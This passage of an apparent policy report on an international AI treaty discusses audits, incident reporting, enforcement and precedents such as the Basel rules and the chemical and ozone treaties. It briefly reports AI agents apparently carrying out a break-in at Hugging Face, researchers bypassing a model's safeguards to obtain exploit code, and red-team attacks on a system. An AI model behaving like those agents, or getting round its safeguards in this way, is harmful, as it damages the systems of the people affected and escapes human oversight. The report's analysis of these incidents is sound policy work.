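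How much such an audit can reveal depends on what the auditors may see and publish. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, and can talk to researchers. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

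The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The arrangement is also voluntary. American companies have separately committed to hiring external auditors, but each can choose its own, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The institute likes this flexibility and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break the commitment. Under a treaty, a rival government would put little trust in an auditor whom the developer had chosen and paid.

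### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the least intrusive check because nobody has to enter a data centre or see a model's weights. A company tells its government when something goes badly wrong, and the government warns others. An article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes proposes a common reporting window of about 72 hours, the same as New York's limit.

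The article notes that aviation, nuclear power and public health already have similar procedures, and says these fields did not wait for treaties, but international agreements have also played a part. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl. The International Health Regulations, which are binding, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

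A treaty would have to say when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates the break-in to 11–13 July 2026, but the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A deadline that ran from discovery would have allowed it to report as late as 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The delay would be up to three days longer if the national regulator also had 72 hours to tell other countries. If an attack is still spreading, a short first warning to everyone at once would be more useful than a complete report.

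Governments can share reports of AI incidents with other countries only if companies report the incidents to them. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Delo points out, and the commitments companies signed at the White House set no reporting deadline. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but it has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

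A company that fears losing its licence has a reason to report a serious incident as minor, so regulators may have to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Even then, reports reveal accidents better than deliberate violations, because a government won't report its own secret weapons programme.

### Responses to a breach

Many breaches will come from weak regulators rather than defiant governments, and the sensible response is to help them. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016 found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there until the country had resolved it. The IAIO could similarly give a country a deadline and send specialists.

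If that failed, the country would lose its certificate, then its access to members' markets and chips. Members could also sanction particular companies, officials or banks, or go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto action. Finke describes a more drastic option, in which members jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. But the hardware does not exist, and a government would have to trust that its rivals would never switch off its computers for any reason other than a breach.

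The United States has shown how quickly a government can cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, and blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating risks and choosing proportionate remedies. Certification could supply that process, but audits are slow. A developer can finish a training run in a few months, so members would also need an emergency power to suspend a certificate while auditors investigated.

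### Relaxing a limit or leaving the agreement

Members that may not relax a limit alone still need a way to relax it together. This matters most for caps on training compute, which could outlast the danger that justified them. Finke recommends a five-year term for such a cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a government eager to resume development might reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to run out.

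Good conditions for raising the cap are hard to write. If the condition were several years without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a calm period under the cap wouldn't show that larger models would be safe. Members might instead require a capable model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Such a condition would therefore have to specify who the testers are and how long they have.

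Finke would let a member leave early only because of extraordinary events, and with four months' notice. That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Similar clauses have caused disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still don't recognise its withdrawal. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

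Certification would give a departing country something to lose, but only if the restrictions began promptly. If the country kept its certificate during the notice period, it could spend four months buying chips for the model it was leaving to build. Members could prevent this by stopping chip exports to the country on the day it gave notice.

### When the violator is too big to exclude

Imagine that a large power's national laboratory trains a model that fails the shared weapons test. The government lets defence companies use it anyway and tells nobody. An employee tells a foreign journalist, and another country's intelligence agency finds supporting evidence. The government refuses to let auditors in, citing national security, so the IAIO withdraws its certificate.

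The other members now have to stop buying the large power's AI products. Suppose those sales are worth 100 a year to it, and it values the forbidden model at 40. A complete ban would cost it more than the model is worth. But its closest allies and most dependent customers account for 65 of the 100, and they keep buying because they decide they can't run their banks and hospitals without its software. The remaining members can impose a loss of only 35, so the large power still gains from the violation.

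If enforcement is a condition of certification, countries that kept buying from a country that lost its certificate should lose theirs too. Members still enforcing the rules would then have to ban imports from those countries as well, and might prefer to abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade, after which enforcement would become optional, if the agreement survived at all. Export controls would do little against a major power that makes its own advanced chips, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto UN sanctions.

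Finke similarly assumes that great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputation. International law also sometimes lets members suspend their own obligations after another member's serious breach. That threat may be useful in a trade dispute, but here carrying it out would mean more countries building models that fail the weapons test.

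A narrower penalty would be easier to sustain. Members could refuse products from the laboratory and the companies that used its model, and keep buying everything else. If those products accounted for 10 of the 100 in sales, the penalty would be less than the 40 the model was worth, but far fewer customers would have a reason to defect. Members could also protect themselves directly, for instance by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would help even if the violator never complied.

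Certification could therefore put heavy pressure on most countries but much less on the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Whether those two would comply depends on what they expect to gain by cheating. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. If their leaders accept this argument, each country mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back, so verification matters more than punishment. If either believes it can secretly gain a decisive lead, losing export sales is unlikely to stop it.

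## What do earlier treaties show about shared limits with national freedom?

Governments have previously agreed on narrow shared limits while keeping most of their own rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, they adopted extra safeguards for the largest banks. They have also banned chemical and biological weapons, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and negotiated a convention on AI. These agreements divide shared from national rules in very different ways, and some have held up much better than others.

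### Banks

Stauffacher models his design on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, countries adopted common rules for the few banks that could bring down the world's financial system, and kept control of the rest of their banking law. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the standards. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, publishes the list of these banks every November.

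The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how a bank gets onto the list. The Committee scores each bank in five equally weighted categories. In each one, the score is the bank's share of the total for a large sample of the world's biggest banks, multiplied by 10,000. The overall score is the average, and the list starts at 130. An invented bank might score as follows:

| Category | Share of the sample | Score |
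|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Activity across borders | 4% | 400 |
| Links with other financial firms | 2.5% | 250 |
| Difficulty of replacing its services | 2% | 200 |
| Complexity | 3.5% | 350 |
| Average | 3% | 300 |

Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, the score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold. The requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, adjusted for risk) for a score of 130 to 229, 1.5% for 230 to 329, and up to 3.5% for 530 or more. With €400 billion in risk-weighted assets, the invented bank would need another €6 billion (1.5%) of shareholders' money to absorb losses. A bank that falls short has to agree on a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on its dividends until it has done so.

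Listed banks must also have additional ways to absorb losses if they fail, plan for an orderly closure, and meet higher expectations for risk management, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The November 2026 list has 29 banks, and only JPMorgan has to hold an extra 2.5%, according to *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026).

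The Basel Committee's *Charter* says that its decisions have no legal force and that it relies on members to write these standards into their own law. So Stauffacher's model for a binding core is a voluntary agreement. He also exaggerates how much was left to each country, because the Committee expects members to apply its standards to all their internationally active banks, not just those on the list. A closer equivalent for AI would be common rules for many general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most dangerous few.

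Supervisors can add a bank to the list even if its score is below 130, though the Committee expects this to be rare. Stauffacher's AI version also drops this option. A model must meet both his compute and capability requirements, so a small but dangerous model could not be added.

The Committee has a rule for disputed cases that an AI treaty could borrow. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for other countries' authorities. If governments treated AI tests this way, a country would need unusually good evidence to clear its own developer's model after an unclear result, and so would a rival that wanted to block it.

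The Basel standards are minimums that countries may exceed, and the United States has done so. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method. The gap may shrink, since the Federal Reserve is preparing to finalise a new surcharge framework, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

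The scheme has had mixed results. The Financial Stability Board (2020) found that listed banks' capital ratios had doubled since 2011. The board (2021) later concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society. However, it had helped design those reforms, and it acknowledged that huge government support had helped banks through the pandemic.

Credit Suisse, a listed bank, failed in 2023. Regulators were supposed to be able to close such a bank without public money, but Switzerland used public money to back a takeover by UBS. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) says the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want her country to be the first to try closing a global bank. Governments may be just as reluctant to use an untested emergency power over AI.

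Three American banks that were not on the list also failed that year. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) cites these failures as evidence that unlisted banks can threaten the financial system. An AI threshold could miss smaller models in the same way.

The scoring method would work badly for AI because it is relative. If a bank stays the same size while the rest of the sample doubles, its score roughly halves, reasonably, since its failure would now matter less to the world economy. But a dangerous AI model doesn't become safer when its rivals improve. Extra capital has no good equivalent for AI either, because it protects against financial losses, not against a pandemic.

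### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty therefore allows a water company to store tonnes of chlorine for disinfecting drinking water, even though an army would break the treaty by dropping chlorine on a town.

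The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make some plastics. Chlorine isn't listed, but using it as a weapon is still illegal because the ban doesn't depend on the schedules.

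Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the acts the treaty bans, including when its citizens commit them abroad, and to set up a national authority. Members choose their own penalties and licensing rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military and industrial sites. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

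By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But some had lied in their declarations. Libya joined in 2004 and hid part of its mustard gas, which a new government revealed after the 2011 revolution. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chlorine and sarin, including in a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a very mild penalty for gassing civilians. Britain also accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

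The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test but no schedules or inspectors. Members may not make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". Each member must enforce this at home. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

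The worst known violator was the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992. South Africa's apartheid government, also a member, developed germs and poisons for assassinations in the 1980s. Iraq built biological weapons after signing the treaty but before ratifying it in 1991, then hid much of the programme from UN inspectors until 1995.

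The two treaties differ in too many ways for their records to show exactly how much inspection helps. Inspectors did not stop Syria, but they helped establish what had happened there. In the Soviet case, other countries suspected violations for more than a decade but had no agreed way to check.

A purpose test is valuable for AI because it covers weapons nobody has thought of yet. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had made their drug-discovery software seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including VX and many new compounds. The researchers made none of them, but under Article II, making any of them for use as a weapon would break the treaty, whether or not the compound was on a schedule.

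An AI treaty could copy this combination. It could ban any use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction, and use compute and capability thresholds only to decide which developers must register and test their models. If a threshold became outdated, inspectors might miss a dangerous model, but using it to make such a weapon would still be illegal.

An inspector can tell from the amount that ten tonnes of sarin is not for research, but this quantity test doesn't work for AI. A company needs only one copy of a model to serve a million users, and a copy used by a hospital looks exactly like a copy used by a terrorist. Biological weapons pose part of the same problem, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from one vial. This is one reason they are harder to inspect than chemical weapons.

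### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of certain chemicals countries may make and consume. Its first list had only eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every UN member has since joined.

The protocol leaves countries free to decide how to meet the limits. It weights each substance by how much it damages ozone, with a weight of 1 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would have a weighted total of 140. To halve that total, it could keep 70 tonnes of CFC-11 and stop using CFC-113, or keep all 50 tonnes of CFC-113 and 30 tonnes of CFC-11. It could make these cuts through taxes, permits or bans, and Article 2 expressly allows stricter national measures.

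Article 4 also restricts trade with countries outside the protocol. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later stopped exporting to them. They also agreed to restrict products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. This suggests that the proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse any import whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country would be hard to carry out, because AI may leave no trace in a product that someone used it to design.

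Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The best-known violation ended fairly well too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although official production had stopped. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

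Air sampling made that discovery possible, because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere and is the same molecule wherever it is made. A secret training run releases nothing that a distant instrument could identify. Ozone was also an easier problem because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Refrigerator makers needed a coolant, but not one that destroyed ozone. With AI, the dangerous ability may be the one that customers want. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may both value a model's skill with viruses, and a substitute without that skill would be useless to both.

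### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. It covers far more than Stauffacher's core, but its duties are much looser.

Countries have to protect principles such as transparency, equality and privacy, assess risks, and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 1 lets them do this through laws, administrative measures or other means, adjusted to how severe and likely the harm is. Under Article 3, each country can either apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures".

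The convention does not list forbidden systems or set a compute threshold. Under Article 16, each country considers whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it finds incompatible with human rights, so two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

Its exemptions also leave out much of what a treaty on catastrophic harm would have to cover. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military model, or one that a developer used only for secret experiments, could easily fall outside the treaty.

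The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, but by the end of 2025 the convention did not have enough ratifications to take effect. Parties have up to two years after joining to file their first report, so there is little evidence yet of how well they will comply.

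The convention's loose terms made it easier to sign. Negotiators wanted a text that could be accepted by both the European Union, which has a detailed AI law, and the United States, which has no comparable federal law. China took no part in the drafting. The convention shows that governments can agree on common principles for AI, but it offers little evidence about whether rivals would accept a firm limit.

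### How the limits change

An outdated limit can be almost as bad as none, so the rules for changing it matter a great deal:

| Agreement | How members change the line | Does the change bind a member that disagrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank standards | The Basel Committee revises the method by consensus; new data change the list each year | No, the standards have no legal force |
| Chemical schedules | A recommended change passes if nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise a conference decides, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Yes, normally after 180 days |
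| Biological weapons ban | Amendment; review conferences can also agree on how to read the text | No, an amendment binds only those who accept it |
| Ozone: limits on listed substances | Adjustment by consensus, or by two-thirds as a last resort | Yes, normally after six months |
| Ozone: new substances | Amendment, which countries ratify | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Amendment, which every party must accept | No, one refusal blocks it |

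The ozone adjustments are the most useful model. The 1987 text only required countries to halve their use of CFCs. As the scientific findings got worse, members agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. These changes applied to all members without another round of ratification. Members can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, so neither group can impose a change on the other. In practice, they have relied on consensus.

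Ratification is much slower. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The ozone treaty's members agreed only in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, the substitutes that turned out to warm the climate, and that amendment took effect in 2019.

An AI treaty could let members adjust a compute threshold by the quick route and require ratification to add a new danger. That would keep the list of dangers short, as Stauffacher wants, without locking in the threshold for a decade. But adjustments would be contentious, because a lower threshold might cover one country's leading company, and a government that lost the vote could leave the treaty.

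Even the quick ways to update shared limits may be too slow for AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in a change that took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The bank capital buffers in the FSB's 2025 list are mostly based on data from the end of 2024 and apply from January 2027, two years later. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a third of its level each year, it would be a ninth of its original level after two years and about a twelfth after 27 months. Setting up the banking method took longer. The Basel Committee introduced it in 2011, and the extra capital requirements became fully effective in 2019, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee.

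Writing the adjustment into the treaty could shorten the delay. For instance, the threshold could fall by two-thirds every year unless members voted to stop it. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the others instead of delaying the talks.

### Copies and double uses

The ozone treaty can work despite some cheating. If countries eliminate 99% of a chemical, the remaining 1% does roughly 1% of the damage. An AI limit may fail after a single violation, because if 99 developers secure their dangerous models and the hundredth publishes its own, anyone can get it.

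AI models are also very easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it anywhere in about 19 minutes. Inspectors could watch members of the chemical treaty destroy a stockpile, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

The older treaties separate good uses from bad ones with methods that depend on physical goods. The ozone treaty's members allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers after banning them in refrigerators, because a manufacturer could count the tonnes that went into each. The uses of a published AI model can't be counted this way. The same user can ask it about vaccines and weapons without the developer or an inspector knowing.

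These comparisons work better for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can check who a customer is, refuse some requests, and keep records for a regulator, much as a chemical supplier does with a dangerous ingredient. A thief could still copy the weights, so the treaty would also need security rules. Advanced chips are the closest match, because few companies make them and they can't be sent over the internet. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage today as it did in 1987.

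## Why would countries without frontier AI join?

Companies in a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, build frontier models. Other countries would also suffer in a catastrophe but have no frontier developers to restrain, and many of their governments worry more about being left without the technology. Stauffacher expects them to reject any treaty that looks like the owners of AI "pulling up the ladder behind them".

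In September 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue, so the figure somewhat overstates how excluded these countries are today.

Computing power is very unevenly spread too. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on known AI supercomputers, about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, although the data covered only 10–20% of the world total. Both counts predate the building boom of 2026.

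Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. She said on Goldberg's podcast, Global Dispatches, that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to block their access, and suspected another non-proliferation treaty. She sees more agreement on safety now. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's report, as quoted in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), how a country perceives extreme risks also depends on how far it has developed or commercialised AI.

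Fear of a catastrophe is a reason for a country without frontier AI to want the treaty, but not much of a reason to join it, because the limits also protect outsiders if the developers' governments comply. Joining means passing laws, paying a regulator and perhaps losing a foreign investor who dislikes inspections. Members therefore have to offer something that outsiders don't get, most obviously access to AI.

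The countries with frontier developers will also soon need the others. Suppose a dangerous model costs $300 million to train today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a similar model would cost about $11 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. A developer trying to avoid the limits could then set up in many places.

### The nuclear bargain

The best-known trade of this kind is in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep that promise. It also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI requires members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

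According to Stauffacher, many people in the global South think the rich countries delivered less than they promised. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amounts, dates or penalties. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict sales of the most sensitive technology. Most developing countries had no say in those rules. In 2008 the group opened nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty, while countries that had kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons for decades still faced restrictions. The nuclear powers also still have their weapons.

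Countries did get something in return, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps about 150 countries in areas such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Only about thirty countries generate nuclear power, partly because reactors are expensive and need a strong electricity grid, which a treaty clause can't supply.

The ozone treaty is probably a better model. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund, paid for by the richer countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The amended text says that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on that help. China and India, which had stayed out until then, both joined within two years. An AI treaty could promise a specific amount of money or chip-hours each year, and let poorer members delay some of their duties if that help didn't arrive.

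Most countries would have less bargaining power in an AI negotiation than the non-nuclear states had in the 1960s. Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb, so its promise not to mattered to other countries. Few countries outside the AI frontier could train a frontier model now, so a similar promise from most of them would matter less.

### What access could mean

Stauffacher thinks adapting open models would bring poorer countries most of AI's value for development. He also proposes regional computing centres, which neighbouring countries would pay for together, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. India already runs a public computing programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

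By a rough calculation, a shared centre with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could train a model the size of Switzerland's Apertus in about ten weeks, assuming the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, or roughly $3 million for each of ten countries, excluding buildings, power and staff. The same centre would need about three years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would give its members useful models of their own without bringing them near the frontier, and would stay well below Stauffacher's threshold.

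Chips may be the easiest thing to provide. Stauffacher warns that donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers to run it. About a third of humanity is still offline, and many governments are too deep in debt to pay for data centres. He wants development banks to finance energy, connectivity, computing and skills together, and to support researchers so they can stay in their own countries.

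His other route is publicly funded open models. The makers of Apertus published its data and training method as well as its weights, so another country can see what went into the model and build on it. Open models like this are valuable to poorer countries, but a government that refuses to join the treaty can download them too, so they give it almost no reason to join. Computing time, money and training are better incentives because members can keep them for one another.

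Once open models become capable enough, they also conflict with the limits. Apertus is far from that point, and a model that helps a clinic in Malawi write up its notes doesn't need expert knowledge of viruses. But open models keep improving, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays roughly the same. Eventually the best open model will fail the stricter test for published weights, and the treaty will then forbid publishing the kind of model it promised to share.

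Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might postpone this. Otherwise, countries would have to use the strongest models on a foreign company's servers, with its safeguards on. That is a reasonable compromise for safety, but it leaves them dependent on the company and its government.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how much that dependence can matter. It came on a Friday evening, three days after Anthropic released the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, according to *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026). It shut the models down worldwide because it could not check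 users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the order cut off legitimate users abroad while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

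The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went first to a set of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over partners abroad. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

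The immediate damage was small, because Fable was so new that few organisations relied on it. Key worries about a repeat, since the order showed that even a close ally can lose access without notice. If such orders became routine, British companies that build on American models would always be behind their American rivals. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the order prompted questions in the House of Lords, where a minister said Britain needed to develop technologies that others can't do without.

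Similar conclusions appeared in the South Korean press. Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) advises the country to keep domestic models for defence and government, to use models from more than one foreign country, and to make itself indispensable, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Most countries can't make themselves indispensable. Using several suppliers is much more practical, and a country could keep an adapted open model in reserve for its hospitals and tax office. The open model would be worse than the best American model, but nobody could switch it off from abroad.

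The order also differed from a shared limit by restricting people by nationality, even though a model that helps someone make a virus is dangerous when Americans use it too. A treaty could require any emergency suspension to cover users at home and in all other member countries, and require the government ordering it to give the other members its reasons within a few days. Service could still be interrupted, since members need the power to stop a dangerous model quickly. But governments would have less reason to use safety as a pretext for cutting off other countries, because their own companies would lose the model too.

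It is doubtful that the United States would accept such a clause, because it has the most to export and would be giving up part of its control over exports. Without the clause, though, governments would have little reason to rely on a promise of access after what happened in June, and more countries may try to train frontier models themselves.

### What buyers can demand

The Strategic Foresight Group thinks countries without frontier models have more power than they use. Importing countries could set safety conditions for any AI system in their markets, wherever the developer is based, an approach the group calls demand-side governance. They could require certification or insurance, or refuse to buy uncertified systems for their ministries and hospitals. The group names Brazil and South Africa for their large markets, the United Arab Emirates for its investment in AI infrastructure, and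 South Korea for its technology and regulators. ICT4Peace lists energy resources as another source of leverage.

The group stresses that such countries would have to coordinate. Suppose ten countries each provide 2% of a developer's profits, and the safety test they want would cost the developer 5% of its profits. If one country required the test alone, the developer would withdraw its product there, because it would rather lose 2% than pay 5%. If all ten required it, the developer would pay for the test to avoid losing 20%. Even three countries would be enough, since together they provide 6%.

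Buyers also lose out when a product leaves their market. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, even though the EU is a far richer market than Brazil or South Africa. Buyers have little leverage over models that a company uses only internally or that people can download for free. They have the most leverage over ordinary commercial services, which are mostly not where the catastrophic dangers lie. But a developer that wants to sell those services may agree to test the underlying model properly, which would benefit everyone.

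Minerals give countries less bargaining power than they seem to. The British Academy's *Rewriting the rules* notes that Australia and Chile lead in lithium mining and the Democratic Republic of Congo in cobalt, but that China has more than half of the world's refining capacity for lithium, cobalt and rare earths. A Congolese export ban would therefore mostly hit Chinese refiners first. Gallage's *Wealth without Agency* uses Congo as a case study of how little strategic freedom mineral wealth can bring.

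AI also accounts for a small share of demand for many of these materials. FP Analytics (2025) cites International Energy Agency estimates that, by 2030, new data centres could raise world demand by about 2% for copper, 3% for rare earths and up to 11% for gallium. A country that withheld copper to influence AI developers would mainly hurt builders and carmakers. Indonesia's 2020 ban on raw nickel ore exports did succeed, but its aim was to get mining companies to build refineries, which is much easier than getting an AI company to do a safety test.

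### Who writes the rules

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different route. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for democracies to form a coalition that coordinates its rules on AI risks, shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, and denies them to adversaries. The coalition would steadily increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

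Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition could not verify what happens in countries it has shut out and would have little legitimacy with people who had no part in writing its rules. He points out that developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits, though weaker hospitals and computer defences leave many more exposed. He proposes starting a UN process on verification and giving the most exposed states a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

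The objection about verification is the stronger of the two. A coalition can regulate its own companies well and still know very little about a laboratory in Shenzhen. Amodei's conditions also go well beyond catastrophic harm, since members would have to reject AI-powered repression. That is an admirable condition for an alliance, but it would exclude China from a limit on engineered viruses. The June order, issued the same month as the essay, cut off the democracies that would presumably be founding members.

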